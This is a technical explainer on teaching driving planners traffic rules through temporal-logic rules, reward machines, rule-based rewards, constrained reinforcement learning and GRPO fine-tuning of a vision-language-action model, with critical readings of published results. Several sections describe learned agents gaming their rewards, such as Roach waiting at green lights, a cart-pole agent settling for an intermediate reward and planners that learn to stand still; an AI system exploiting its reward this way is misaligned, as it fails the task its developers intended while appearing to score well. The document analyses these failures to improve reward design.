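Favouring "and" has the side effect of favouring rules that apply in more situations. Joining "if A, then C" and "if B, then C" with "and" requires C whenever either condition holds, whereas joining them with "or" requires C only when both hold. The printed proof of what the method can express uses "and" where it needs "or", but it works with that correction.

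The rules that the program found almost every time include "always stay in the drivable area" and "if the car exceeds the speed limit, it eventually overtakes". The second rule describes what drivers do, and it permits speeding while overtaking whether or not the law does, because Xiong and colleagues treat every demonstration as correct. In scenes with little overtaking, the program sometimes found a plain speed limit instead.

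They tested the learned rules in closed loop on nuPlan, using them to choose among 15 trajectories proposed by a separate planner. With simulated traffic that reacts to the car, the learned rules scored 0.93 out of 1, hand-written rules 0.91 and a neural network trained to score trajectories 0.81. With recorded traffic, the scores were 0.92, 0.90 and 0.79. These scores combine safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort, so the learned rules' 0.02 advantage over hand-written rules could come from any of them. Scoring the proposed trajectories requires knowing where all other vehicles will be for the next four seconds, and the test assumes the car has this information. A real car would have to predict it, so the rules would be applied to uncertain forecasts.

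### Searching with rules while an unchanged policy runs

Rules can also steer an imitation policy without any retraining. Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *Follow The Rules*, did this for simulated light aircraft at an airfield without a control tower, where pilots are supposed to fly a rectangular pattern before landing. The policy learned from 111 days of recorded flights, in which pilots followed the pattern with many variations. At each step, a tree search simulates sequences of 20-second manoeuvres and explores the action with the highest value of

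$$U = Q + c_1\, P\, \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{state}}}}{1+N_{\text{action}}} + c_2\, H .$$

$Q$ is the average value of earlier simulations with this action, based on how often aircraft fly in each place. $P$ is the probability that the policy gives the action, one $N$ counts visits to the state and the other counts tries of the action, and $H$ is the average robustness of the resulting trajectories. Suppose the policy gives action A a probability of 0.7 and action B 0.3, the search has tried each once, both have the same $Q$, and both constants are 1. Leaving out $Q$, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.21 without the rule term. If A has a robustness of −0.4 and B of +0.3, adding the rule term changes the scores to 0.09 for A and 0.51 for B, so B ranks higher.

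Across 100 random pairs of start and destination, the rule term raised the share of flights that reached their destination from 0.1 to 0.7, and a normalised rule score from 0.4 to 0.8. Much of this improvement has little to do with traffic rules, because the take-off formula only requires the flight to eventually reach its destination, so the rule term guided the search there. Take-offs improved the most, from almost none succeeding to almost all. Landings, whose formula describes the pattern, improved from about 0.2 to 0.6 on average, but landings from the east did not improve.

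A developer can edit the rules of such a system without changing the network. Aloor and colleagues point out that the search is only biased towards following the rules and doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will follow them. The aircraft chooses its next manoeuvre at random, in proportion to how often the search tried each one, so it will sometimes take a branch that the search has already found to break the rules.

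## Rewarding rule compliance in reinforcement learning

Unlike a rule loss, a rule reward does not have to be differentiable, because reinforcement learning only makes the actions that came before good results more likely. In policy-gradient methods, the weights $\theta$ change in the direction

$$\nabla J(\theta) = E\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The advantage $A_t$ is the difference between the return after that action and the return expected beforehand. A second network, the critic, usually supplies the expected return, though some fine-tuning methods compare several plans for the same scene instead. The rule affects only the number $A_t$, so the formula contains no derivative of the rule. A yes-or-no test therefore works as well as a smooth margin, and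 so does a collision check inside a simulator whose equations nobody can differentiate.

Learning from rewards takes a great deal of driving, because a reward scores what the planner did but doesn't show how to improve it. The planner also has to obey a rule by chance before it can learn from the reward for obeying it. Suppose an untrained planner chooses an action ten times a second and, at a stop sign, stands still with a probability of 0.3 at each step. It will stand still for a full second about once in 170,000 attempts. Developers therefore often reward intermediate steps too, but planners can learn to collect those rewards without finishing the task.

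### Why a rule about the past needs memory

A traffic rule may require a car to stand still for one second before entering a junction. Two cars could be at the same position, half a metre from the line, and rolling forward at 1 m/s in identical surroundings, when only one of them has already stopped. A planner that receives only position, speed and surroundings has to treat both cars alike.

Suppose the reward for entering the junction is 5 points if the car has stopped and −10 points if it hasn't, and half of the cars that reach this position in training have stopped. The average reward is then −2.5 points for entering and 0 for waiting, so the planner learns never to enter.

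Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. As Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) explain in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, STL robustness breaks this assumption because it depends on the whole trajectory, so learning can become unstable or diverge. One remedy is to add past states to the planner's input, but at ten steps a second, a rule that covers five seconds needs fifty past states.

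A reward machine stores much less. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, and Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) extended it in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*. The machine has a finite set of states and a starting state. One function determines the next machine state from the events that occur in the traffic scene, and another assigns a reward to each transition. In the extended version, an event can be an STL formula over the recent past, such as "for the last second, the car has been within 2 metres of the line and slower than 0.1 m/s". The stop-sign rule then needs three states:

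| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet stopped (start) | Car has stood at the line for one second | Stopped | 0 |
| Not yet stopped (start) | Car enters the junction | Finished | −10 |
| Stopped | Car enters the junction | Finished | +5 |

If none of these events occurs, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. The planner also receives the machine state as input, so it can now distinguish the two rolling cars. The reward for entering is −10 in the state "not yet stopped" and +5 in the state "stopped", and the planner can learn a separate action for each.

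After training, the planner no longer needs the reward but still needs the machine state, so the car has to run the machine on the road and recognise the events from its sensors. If the car misjudges its distance to the line and the machine never reaches "stopped", a well-trained planner will wait there indefinitely.

### Adding clocks to the memory

The stop-sign machine does not record how long the car has been stationary. A car that stopped 0.2 seconds ago and one that stopped 0.9 seconds ago are both in the state "not yet stopped". This does little harm here, because both cars should remain stationary. Elapsed time matters more for the following-distance rule, R_G1, which gives the ego vehicle 3 seconds to restore the gap after a cut-in. How hard it should brake depends on how many of those seconds are left.

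Gómez Ruiz and colleagues give the planner the current robustness of the event formulas, which works best for formulas that cover a short time. Bozkurt and colleagues translate the STL formula into an automaton that adds an entry with its own clock to a list whenever a new deadline begins. If two cars cut in one second apart, R_G1 needs two clocks. The list held up to 50 entries in their experiments. A rule that creates many deadlines at once can fill the list, and the automaton then discards any new entry along with its reward.

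They tested this on five simulated control tasks, one with a cart and pole and four with robot arms or hands. The easier formula required the system to visit one region and then another while staying within safe limits. The harder one also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The comparison methods used other kinds of memory, either the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values or a recurrent network, which carries a learned summary from step to step.

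On the easier formula, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100% and beat the alternatives on every task but one. On the harder formula, the alternatives did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near its best possible rate. An episode lasted at most 500 steps, so the longest history contained everything the planner needed, but the network apparently could not learn to extract the deadlines from it. However, the alternatives also received a different reward, the running STL robustness, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of better memory from that of a better reward.

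### When the planner collects the intermediate reward

A reward machine can give rewards for partial progress, which helps with a beginner that never stands still for a full second. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent must pick up a key and then open a door. On the largest grid, the agent with the reward machine averaged 0.98 out of 1, and the ordinary agent averaged 0.20. On a 7 × 7 grid, both scored 0.97. The ordinary agent received a reward only for opening the door, which random search seldom achieves on a large grid.

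Their cart-pole experiment shows how such rewards can fail. The cart has to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right, with the pole upright. It receives 1 point per step at first, 2 points per step once it has visited A, and 10 points per step in B. In some training runs, the agent visited A and stayed on the left, because it could reliably get 2 points per step there and moving to B risked dropping the pole. Those runs levelled off at around 800 points, while successful ones reached about 3,000.

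Gómez Ruiz and colleagues described the trap with an STL formula that is true if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting at some time between steps 100 and 200. A second reward machine ended the episode whenever this formula became true. All ten training runs then reached about 3,000 points.

A stop-sign machine could fail in the same way if it gave one point for every second in the state "stopped". The planner would then get the most reward by staying at the line forever. Training would look healthy at first because the reward would rise as the planner learned to stop. The reward would then level off while the share of cars crossing the junction stayed near zero. Rewarding the stop only once avoids this, provided that the car can't get the reward again by reversing and stopping a second time.

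They also applied reward machines to a simple highway simulator. The events included driving too close to another car for ten steps and staying out of the right lane for ten steps. Changing the reward for staying out of the right lane changed how often the agent kept right, as intended, but the developers still had to balance that reward against the others by hand.

### Robustness as the reward

Using robustness directly as the reward at each step can favour a car that breaks the rule, because reinforcement learning adds rewards up, whereas the robustness of an "always" rule is a minimum. In the five-step trace used earlier, the gap margins of 4.0, 2.5, 0.8, −0.6 and 1.2 metres add up to 7.9, even though the car breaks the rule at the fourth step. A car that keeps a constant margin of 1 metre never breaks the rule but receives a total of only 5.

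Rewarding the planner once, at the end of the drive, with the robustness of the whole trajectory avoids this sum, but training still averages the reward over drives. Suppose one planner scores +10 in 30% of its drives and −1 in the rest. Its average is 2.3, although it breaks the rule in 70% of drives. A planner that always scores +1 never breaks the rule but has a lower average. For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues maximise the probability of satisfying the formula and report average robustness only as an additional measure.

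*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) uses robustness to help a conventional planner plan further ahead. The planner generates candidate trajectories that last 2 seconds, removes those that are infeasible or would collide, and picks the remaining one with the lowest cost. At 25 m/s, the car travels 50 metres in that time. If it is overtaking a long truck when a no-overtaking sign comes within that range, it may no longer have room to move back to the right lane.

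Huang and colleagues therefore train only a critic, which estimates the value $V(s)$, the expected sum of rewards from state $s$ onwards. The conventional planner replaces the network that would normally choose the actions. It adds $-V(s)$ to the cost of the states along each candidate trajectory, so it favours trajectories that lead to states from which the car can keep the rules later.

They trained a separate critic for each of three rules: R_G1, a rule against driving faster than traffic in the lanes to the left (R_I2), and a new rule that a car must be in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign (R_I6). They inserted a sign into each of 100 highD scenarios because the recordings contain none. They rank R_G1 first, R_I6 second and R_I2 last, but the planner combines the critics as a weighted cost, and the weighting does not enforce that order.

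### How to read a critic's training curves

A critic trained on robustness alone gave lower values to states closer to the destination, because fewer steps remained in which to collect rewards. For example, with a reward of 1 per step and no discounting, a state 50 steps from the goal has a value of 50, and a state 5 steps away has a value of 5. A planner that prefers high values would then have a reason to stay away from the goal. Huang and colleagues added a reward for progress, with a weight of 8 compared with 10 for robustness.

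They judged the critics mainly by their explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G_t - V(s_t))}{\mathrm{Var}(G_t)} ,$$

where $G_t$ is the return that the car really collected. A value of 1 means that the critic predicts all differences between returns. For R_G1 it rose steadily to about 0.9. For R_I2, which depends on many other vehicles, it jumped up and down, and the finished critic's values were erratic too.

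Explained variance measures how well the critic predicts returns, so it can rise even as the policy earns less reward. For R_G1, it rose while the average reward per episode fell from about 300 to 150 within the first 50 training steps on the plot and stayed there. Huang and colleagues suggest early overfitting as the cause. Explained variance also ignores constant errors, so a critic that overestimates every return by 50 can still score 1.

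The other evidence is a set of maps showing the value of each position on the road. With a sign at 300 metres, the ordinary rule score began to fall at 250 metres, where the baseline first detected the sign. The critic's values began to fall at about 230 metres, and earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car further to the left needs more time to move over. At 25 m/s, the extra 20 metres give the car 0.8 seconds more. But the critic's input included the distance to the sign from 100 metres away, so a baseline with the same detection range might also have reacted earlier.

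Huang and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the baseline, but they report no violation rates for either. A map can show that the critic assigns a low value to the left lane before a sign, but not how often the car leaves that lane in time. The inputs they list also describe only the present scene, so the critic for R_G1 has no direct record of how long ago another car cut in and can't determine whether the 3-second exception still applies.

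### Making a necessary violation cheap

Some rewards have to allow a violation. If an obstacle blocks the lane, German law permits a driver to cross a solid line that is normally off limits. A fixed penalty for crossing has the same drawback here as a fixed weight in a rule loss. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, change the penalty with the situation, using a rulebook with collision avoidance at the top and "stay in the lane" and "stay on the road" together below it. Their rule reward amounts to

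$$r_{\text{rules}} = -\,c_{\text{col}}\,[\text{collision}] \;-\; \rho\, l\,\big(c_{\text{lane}}\,[\text{out of lane}] + [\text{off the road}]\big).$$

Each bracket equals 1 if any state in the planned trajectory breaks its rule and 0 otherwise. Here $l$ is the distance driven in the last step, and the constants $c$ scale the penalties. The coefficient $\rho$ is 1 in ordinary driving and drops to 0.1 as the car approaches an obstacle. In a rulebook with more levels, each additional level multiplies the penalty by its own coefficient. The total reward also includes 60 points for reaching the end in the right lane, or 10 for reaching it beside that lane, and subtracts $l$ whenever the speed is below 10 or above 50 km/h.

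For example, suppose $l$ is in metres, $c_{\text{lane}}$ is 1 and the car needs 30 metres in the opposite lane to get round the obstacle. With $\rho = 1$, the penalty is 30 points, which leaves 30 of the 60 points awarded for finishing. With $\rho = 0.1$, the penalty is 3 points, which leaves 57. Passing is worthwhile in both cases, but the lower penalty makes it much easier for the planner to learn this. The car receives no penalty for standing still behind the obstacle, because the formula multiplies the speed and lane penalties by the distance driven. Early in training, a planner that stops the car therefore avoids every penalty until it happens to discover the reward for finishing.

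The lower coefficient also cuts the penalty for leaving the road to a tenth, although the legal exception is for crossing the solid line. If the pavement were the shorter way round, driving on it might earn a higher reward. Because the reward is still a weighted sum, the total penalty for enough lane violations can in principle exceed the penalty for a collision.

Bogdoll and colleagues trained the planner in 800 of 1,000 simulated scenarios, each with an 80-metre route and one object in the lane. The planner received a top-down view of the road and chose only how far to the side its next trajectory should end. It trained on normal driving for the first 3,000 of 40,000 steps. The researchers compared two learning algorithms, Rainbow and DreamerV3, the second of which also learns a model of its environment and trains in that model.

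Both algorithms failed when they controlled steering and acceleration directly, and adding the rulebook reward made no clear difference. When DreamerV3 chose trajectories instead, it learned to pass most obstacles, and the rulebook reward improved its results further. Most of the success therefore came from choosing trajectories. Bogdoll and colleagues plot completion over training but give no final rate, saying only that it stayed below 100%. Their completion score gives full marks for reaching the end in the right lane, half marks for reaching it beside the lane, and none otherwise. It does not measure whether the car crossed the line only when it had to.

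In most failures, the car returned to its lane too early. The reward function may encourage this, because it still penalizes every metre in the opposite lane and the car must be back in its own lane to earn the largest reward. In a training log, this failure would appear as fewer lane violations and more collisions with the side of the obstacle.

The reward program received exact data from the simulator on when the car was approaching an obstacle, whereas the finished planner has to recognise from the image alone when the exception applies. Except in the short introductory phase, every scenario contained an obstacle that justified crossing the line, so the scenarios provide little evidence that the planner would stay behind it when crossing was merely convenient.

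### How Roach learned to wait at green lights

Many driving rewards measure how closely a planner matches the speed, position and heading set by hand-written rules. Roach, a planner from 2021, uses such a reward. When Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach for *CaRL*, it sometimes learned to wait at green traffic lights.

The reward for speed caused this. At a red light, the right speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step without any risk of a collision. Lights in the simulator, CARLA, are often red for a long time and green only briefly. As an invented example, if the light is green for 5 seconds and red for 30, and the right speed earns 1 point per second, an agent early in training that sets off on green and crashes 5 seconds later collects 5 points. If it stays still, it collects 30 points, all during the red light.

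Many training runs eventually escaped this habit, but traces of it remained. A fully trained Roach planner slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and accelerated to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it slowed to catch the next red phase. This planner never broke the traffic-light rule, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only red-light violations. A developer would notice the problem in other metrics, such as the time spent standing at green lights or the share of the route completed.

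### Multiplying progress by penalties

Jaeger and colleagues replaced this sum of payments with a single one, for progress along the route:

$$r_t = \Delta_t \cdot \prod_i p_{i,t} \;-\; T .$$

$\Delta_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed in this step. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ is 1 while the car obeys a certain rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 when it breaks that rule. A major infraction ends the episode, so the car can't earn any more reward for progress. $T$ is an additional penalty of 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. CaRL's reward is built from rules, but it doesn't use temporal logic.

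The whole route is worth at most 100 points, and waiting at a light earns none, so Roach's trick no longer increases the reward. Because waiting loses no points, a planner also doesn't gain by crashing to avoid a long wait, which it did in the example from Knox and colleagues. A planner can still break a minor rule to avoid a collision. If it completes 0.1% of the route in a step with a penalty factor of 0.5, it earns 0.05 points instead of 0.1, which is far better than ending the episode.

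The formula has its own weak points, which a developer can check in advance:

- **Violations at a standstill.** A car that has stopped on a pedestrian crossing makes no progress, and any factor multiplied by zero is zero. The violation is free unless the penalty continues after the car moves off. Jaeger and colleagues allow for this by applying some penalties over several steps.
- **Speeding that pays.** Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so a faster car gains by collecting its points earlier. On a long route, driving 20% too fast raises the income per second by 20%. The factor for speeding must therefore be below 1/1.2, or 0.83, to make it unprofitable.
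- **Penalties that block learning.** A beginner can't avoid jerky driving. If the factor for comfort were 0, it would never earn anything, so Jaeger and colleagues keep such factors above 0. A large $T$ would have a similar effect, because a beginner who crashes often would learn not to set off.

This reward gives the planner less guidance at each step than Roach's does, and at first it performed worse. Changing the size of the mini-batch, the number of recorded steps averaged for each weight update, changed the result. The table shows CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a factor for each infraction. Values are means and standard deviations over five training runs.

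| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, the planner trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes. It lost the reward for speed but still received the rewards for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that averaging over more steps removes the random variation that had helped training escape such local optima. CaRL's reward includes nothing for standing still, and its runs also became more consistent.

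At their best mini-batch sizes, the two rewards differ by only 4 points, less than the variation between the Roach runs. CaRL's reward is more practical because it works with large mini-batches, which let many simulators collect data in parallel. When Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps and the mini-batch size from 1,024 to 16,384, the driving score rose from 31 to 64.

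### CaRL's benchmark scores

The CARLA test has 36 routes, each 1 to 2 kilometres long with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. CaRL scored 64. Think2Drive, another planner trained by reinforcement learning, scored 7 in a reproduction by Jaeger and colleagues. PlanT scored 62. PDM-Lite, the rule-based planner that PlanT imitates, scored 73, partly because it is given in advance the type of dangerous situation that will come next.

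Roach scored 22 with its original training settings and 34 with better ones, so CaRL's lead over it is 30 to 42 points. Not all of that lead comes from the reward, because CaRL also trained on 30 times as many steps and could see 78 metres ahead instead of 30. CaRL's most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by cars that had run a red light.

On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with traffic that reacts to the car. The best purely learned competitor scored 89.6 and 82.7, and the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 92.8 and 92.1. Like FLoRA's nuPlan scores, these are not compliance rates, and they leave out some rules. For example, nuPlan doesn't penalise ignoring stop signs, and Jaeger and colleagues removed the signs from CaRL's input to save computing time.

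Training for twice as many steps with a different reward raised the scores to 93.9 and 93.1, above PDM-Closed. The reward is a weighted sum of progress, time to collision, speed and comfort, with the benchmark's weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2. A stationary car can earn the last three, which make up 11 of the 16 points. In CARLA, the planner again learned not to drive when trained with this kind of reward. On nuPlan, it still learned to drive, because each episode starts at the human driver's speed and replayed traffic may run into a stopped car.

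### Ranking the objectives

A planner can learn a separate value for each objective and compare actions lexicographically, in order of priority, instead of adding the objectives together. Bozkurt and colleagues mention this as a possible extension of their reward machines.

Suppose a planner at a junction has these estimates for its three options:

| Action | Expected collisions | Expected rule violations | Progress (m) |
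|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.000 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Go after the next car | 0.001 | 0.0 | 8 |
| Go now | 0.002 | 0.6 | 10 |

Under a strict ranking, the planner waits, because waiting has the fewest expected collisions. It will make the same choice at the next step and may never leave. If the developer treats actions as equal when their expected collisions differ by no more than 0.002, all three actions remain. The second objective then removes "go now", and the planner chooses to go after the next car because that makes more progress than waiting.

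The tolerance has to be larger than the error in the estimates, or noise will determine which actions are kept. But tolerances add up over a drive, so a planner that accepts 0.002 extra expected collisions at each of 100 decisions may cause 0.2 more collisions than necessary. If the tolerance is too small, the car hardly moves during training, and the top objective has excellent values while the curves for all the others stay flat. The lower objectives may not improve with more training, since the planner never tries the actions it would need to learn about them.

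### Limiting violations with a multiplier

In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer sets a limit on violations instead of a weight. The planner maximises its expected return $J(\pi)$, for instance from progress, while the expected number of violations per drive, $C(\pi)$, must not exceed a limit $d$. The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which acts as an adjustable price for violations. The planner is trained to maximise

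$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big),$$

and after each round the program updates the price from the measured number of violations $\hat C$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. $C$ can count violations of any formula, so it needs no gradient, but a formula about the past still needs memory. Bozkurt and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Ikemoto and Ushio that applies this method to STL constraints and supplies the memory by adding recent states to the planner's input.

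Suppose the limit is 0.1 violations per drive and $\eta$ is 2. If the planner averages 0.5 violations per drive in one round, the penalty weight rises by 0.8. The weight can fall by at most 0.2 per round, even if the planner stops breaking rules, because the violation rate can't drop below zero. Undoing the increase therefore takes at least four rounds.

This asymmetry can make training oscillate. Violations raise the penalty weight until the safest policy is to stand still. The weight then falls slowly while the car stays put, until the planner starts to drive again and violations jump back up. Smaller adjustments dampen the swings but take longer to reach a suitable weight. If no policy that the planner can learn meets the limit, the weight keeps rising, and progress eventually counts for almost nothing. A developer should therefore plot the penalty weight, violations and progress together,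 since any one of these curves can look acceptable in the middle of a swing.

Even after training converges, the constraint limits only the average number of rule violations per drive. A planner that meets a limit of 0.1 may break one rule in every tenth drive, or ten rules in every hundredth.

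## Fine-tuning a pretrained driving model with rule rewards

A planner trained only on rewards starts out unable to drive, so much of its training goes into basic skills that have little to do with traffic law. Developers can avoid this by starting with a network that has already learned to drive by imitation and using rule rewards only to correct it. Many of these networks are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are general image and text models that developers have further trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into driving commands.

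Correcting such a network in closed loop still takes a lot of computation, because the simulator has to render camera images for each of the many exploratory steps (*OPTED*, 2026). In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) avoid this rendering by showing the model recorded images instead of letting it drive during training. A program calculates what each proposed action would do over the next moment. A single graphics card with 16 GB of memory was enough for the training. They write the rules in first-order logic instead of STL, so each check returns only a pass or a fail.

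### Three checks from the UK Highway Code

The model has 2 billion parameters. It receives one front-camera image, the car's speed and other measurements as text, and a navigation command such as "turn left". It outputs a throttle value between 0 and 1, a steering value between −1 and 1, and a written explanation, but no brake value.

In the first stage, the model imitates an automated, rule-based driver in CARLA, using about 20,000 recorded images. The loss adds the squared error in throttle and steering to the error in reproducing a reference explanation.

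The second stage requires identifying which rules apply in each image. Another vision-language model, which does not change during training, answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the scene, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is waiting to cross. From the answers, the reasoning program PyReason works out which rules are active and how strict they are.

| Check | Requirement | Violation |
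|---|---|---|
| Safe speed (Rule 125) | The lowest of four speed thresholds, for road layout, other road users, weather and visibility | The projected speed is higher |
| Following distance (Rule 126) | A base stopping distance times the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle | The projected gap is smaller |
| Road-user priority (Rule H) | Slow down for people with priority, for example pedestrians at a zebra crossing or at a side road the car is turning into | The car does not begin to slow down |

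The priority check is lenient because a car that begins to slow down passes the check even if it then drives over the crossing in front of the pedestrian. An STL formula with "until" could require the car to stay behind the crossing until the pedestrian has left it, but a program would need a longer trajectory to evaluate this requirement.

### Scoring four candidate actions

For each image, the training program treats the model's throttle and steering as the centre of a normal distribution and draws four candidate actions from it. A simple vehicle model projects the car's motion under each candidate, and the program checks the result against the $n$ active rules. Candidate $a_i$ earns

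$$R_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} s_r(a_i) + 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass},i}}{n} - \lVert a_i - a^* \rVert^2 ,$$

where $s_r$ is +1 if the candidate passes rule $r$ and −1 if it fails, $n_{\text{pass},i}$ is the number of rules it passes, and $a^*$ is the expert's action. The last term is the imitation penalty.

The program then has to turn these rewards into advantages. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning in language models, does this without a critic. It compares several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the expected return:

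$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} .$$

Dagda and colleagues compare GRPO with two variants. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") does not divide by the standard deviation. GDPO normalises the rule reward and the imitation penalty separately before combining them.

In the following invented scene, all three rules are active. The third candidate passes two of them, so its reward is 0.33 + 0.03 − 0.02, or about 0.35. The four rewards average 0.47.

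| Candidate | Rules passed | Imitation penalty | Reward | Advantage, Dr. GRPO | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.85 | +0.38 | +0.74 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.05 | 1.00 | +0.53 | +1.03 | +1.17 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.35 | −0.12 | −0.23 | +0.35 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.33 | −0.79 | −1.53 | −0.72 |

If the candidates differed only in throttle and the expert used 0.50, their throttle values could be 0.05, 0.28, 0.36 and 0.40. Dr. GRPO would then lower the throttle, because only the two lowest values have positive advantages. All three methods limit how much one update can change an action's probability. Unlike Dr. GRPO, GRPO and GDPO also penalize drift from the first-stage model.

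In this example, GDPO ranks the first candidate last, although that candidate follows every rule and the fourth breaks two. The separate normalisation gives differences in the imitation penalty as much influence as differences in rule compliance.

GRPO's division causes a different problem between scenes, where it trains the model as strongly on a trivial difference in throttle as on a broken rule. If all four candidates pass every rule and their imitation penalties are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, GRPO gives the best one an advantage of +1.34, more than it gives any candidate in the table. Dr. GRPO gives it +0.015.

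None of these methods can learn about a rule from a group in which all four candidates fail it, because each candidate gets the same −1, which cancels out. If one in twenty sampled actions passes the priority check, about 81% of groups contain no passing action.

### Results on held-out images

Dagda and colleagues tested the models on about 3,600 held-out images. They fine-tuned the same first-stage model three times, each with a different random seed. They report a rule score between −1 and +1, averaged over the frames in which the rule was active. The table converts all the scores to violation rates, so a score of 0.92 becomes (1 − 0.92)/2, or 4%.

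| | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Safe-speed violations | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Following-distance violations | 12.7% | 10.8% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Priority violations | 100% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% |

The overall pass rates of the three methods differ by less than their standard deviation of 0.5 points. Dr. GRPO does noticeably better only on priority, but it was also trained without the drift penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from the change of method or from dropping the penalty.

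The imitation-only model had an overall pass rate of 92.9% but failed the priority check in every frame where it was active. If the overall rate counts each active check once, priority made up less than 7.1% of the checks, because the other rules sometimes failed too. Shares of roughly 75% for speed, 24% for following distance and 1% for priority would reproduce both the 92.9% and the 97.6%. With those shares, only about 50 frames would have tested priority if the speed check was active in every frame.

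This estimate is rough because the 92.9% has a standard deviation of one percentage point. Dagda and colleagues say they chose the test scenarios so that every rule was active in enough frames, but they don't report how many frames each rule was active in. Zero violations in 50 frames would be far weaker evidence than zero in 1,000.

The Dr. GRPO model also drives more cautiously. On straight roads it brakes in 38.7% of cases and accelerates in 4%, compared with about 30% and 10% for the other two methods. "Braking" presumably means applying too little throttle to hold the speed, since the model can't operate the brake.

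### Did the rule rewards cause the improvement?

Dagda and colleagues retrained the Dr. GRPO model three times, leaving a different rule out of the reward each time, to find out what each rule contributed.

| Rules in the reward | Priority violations | Safe-speed violations | Following-distance violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without priority | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
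| Without safe speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

They conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. The table supports this for following distance, where violations rise noticeably only when that rule is missing. It doesn't support the conclusion for priority, where violations rise to between 4.4% and 6.1% whichever rule is missing. This is odd, because removing either of the other two rules increases the weight of a priority violation from a third of the rule reward to a half.

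Priority violations fall from 100% to 6.1% even when the reward contains no priority rule, so something other than that rule must cause most of the improvement. The speed check may be one cause, because its threshold depends on nearby road users and so may reward slowing down for pedestrians.

The imitation penalty is another possible explanation. Before fine-tuning, the model's throttle was off by 47% on average, with a root-mean-square error of 48%. These figures can only be so close if the error was similar in nearly every frame. A model that always pressed the throttle about halfway while the expert used either none or all of it would produce such errors, and it would hardly ever slow down. Fine-tuning with Dr. GRPO reduced the average error to 19%. The second stage may therefore have finished the imitation that the first stage left incomplete, and the model may have begun to slow for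 pedestrians because the expert did.

A control run with only the imitation penalty would test this explanation, but Dagda and colleagues report none. Without one, their results don't separate the effect of the rule rewards from that of further imitation.

Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The model trained with all three rules has a following-distance violation rate of 5.9% in this experiment, but its rule score in the main results corresponds to a rate of about 10%. Its average steering error is 5.4% in one table and 6.5% in the other. The 2.1-point gain from including the following-distance rule in the reward is smaller than the unexplained difference between the two violation rates.

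### Testing with the evaluator used in training

The test runs in open loop and uses the same program that calculated the rewards. If the image model fails to detect a pedestrian, the priority check is inactive, so the planner receives no penalty in training and the test doesn't count a failure.

The image model can also detect things that aren't there. On icy roads, the imitation-only model passed the speed check in 43.6% of frames, compared with 98% or more in the other listed conditions. Fine-tuning raised the icy-road pass rate to 100%. But Dagda and colleagues describe their recordings as covering clear and rainy weather, so some of the "icy" roads may have been only wet. If so, the planner learned to drive slowly where the image model mistook wet roads for icy ones, and the test gave it credit for doing so.

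Recorded images also limit what the following-distance check can measure, because the expert's driving determined the gap in each image. If the expert was much too close to the car ahead, no action can restore the distance in one short step, so all four candidates fail in training and the planner fails in the test. This might explain the small improvement at least as well as Dagda and colleagues' explanation that the rule requires reasoning about how several vehicles interact over a longer time.

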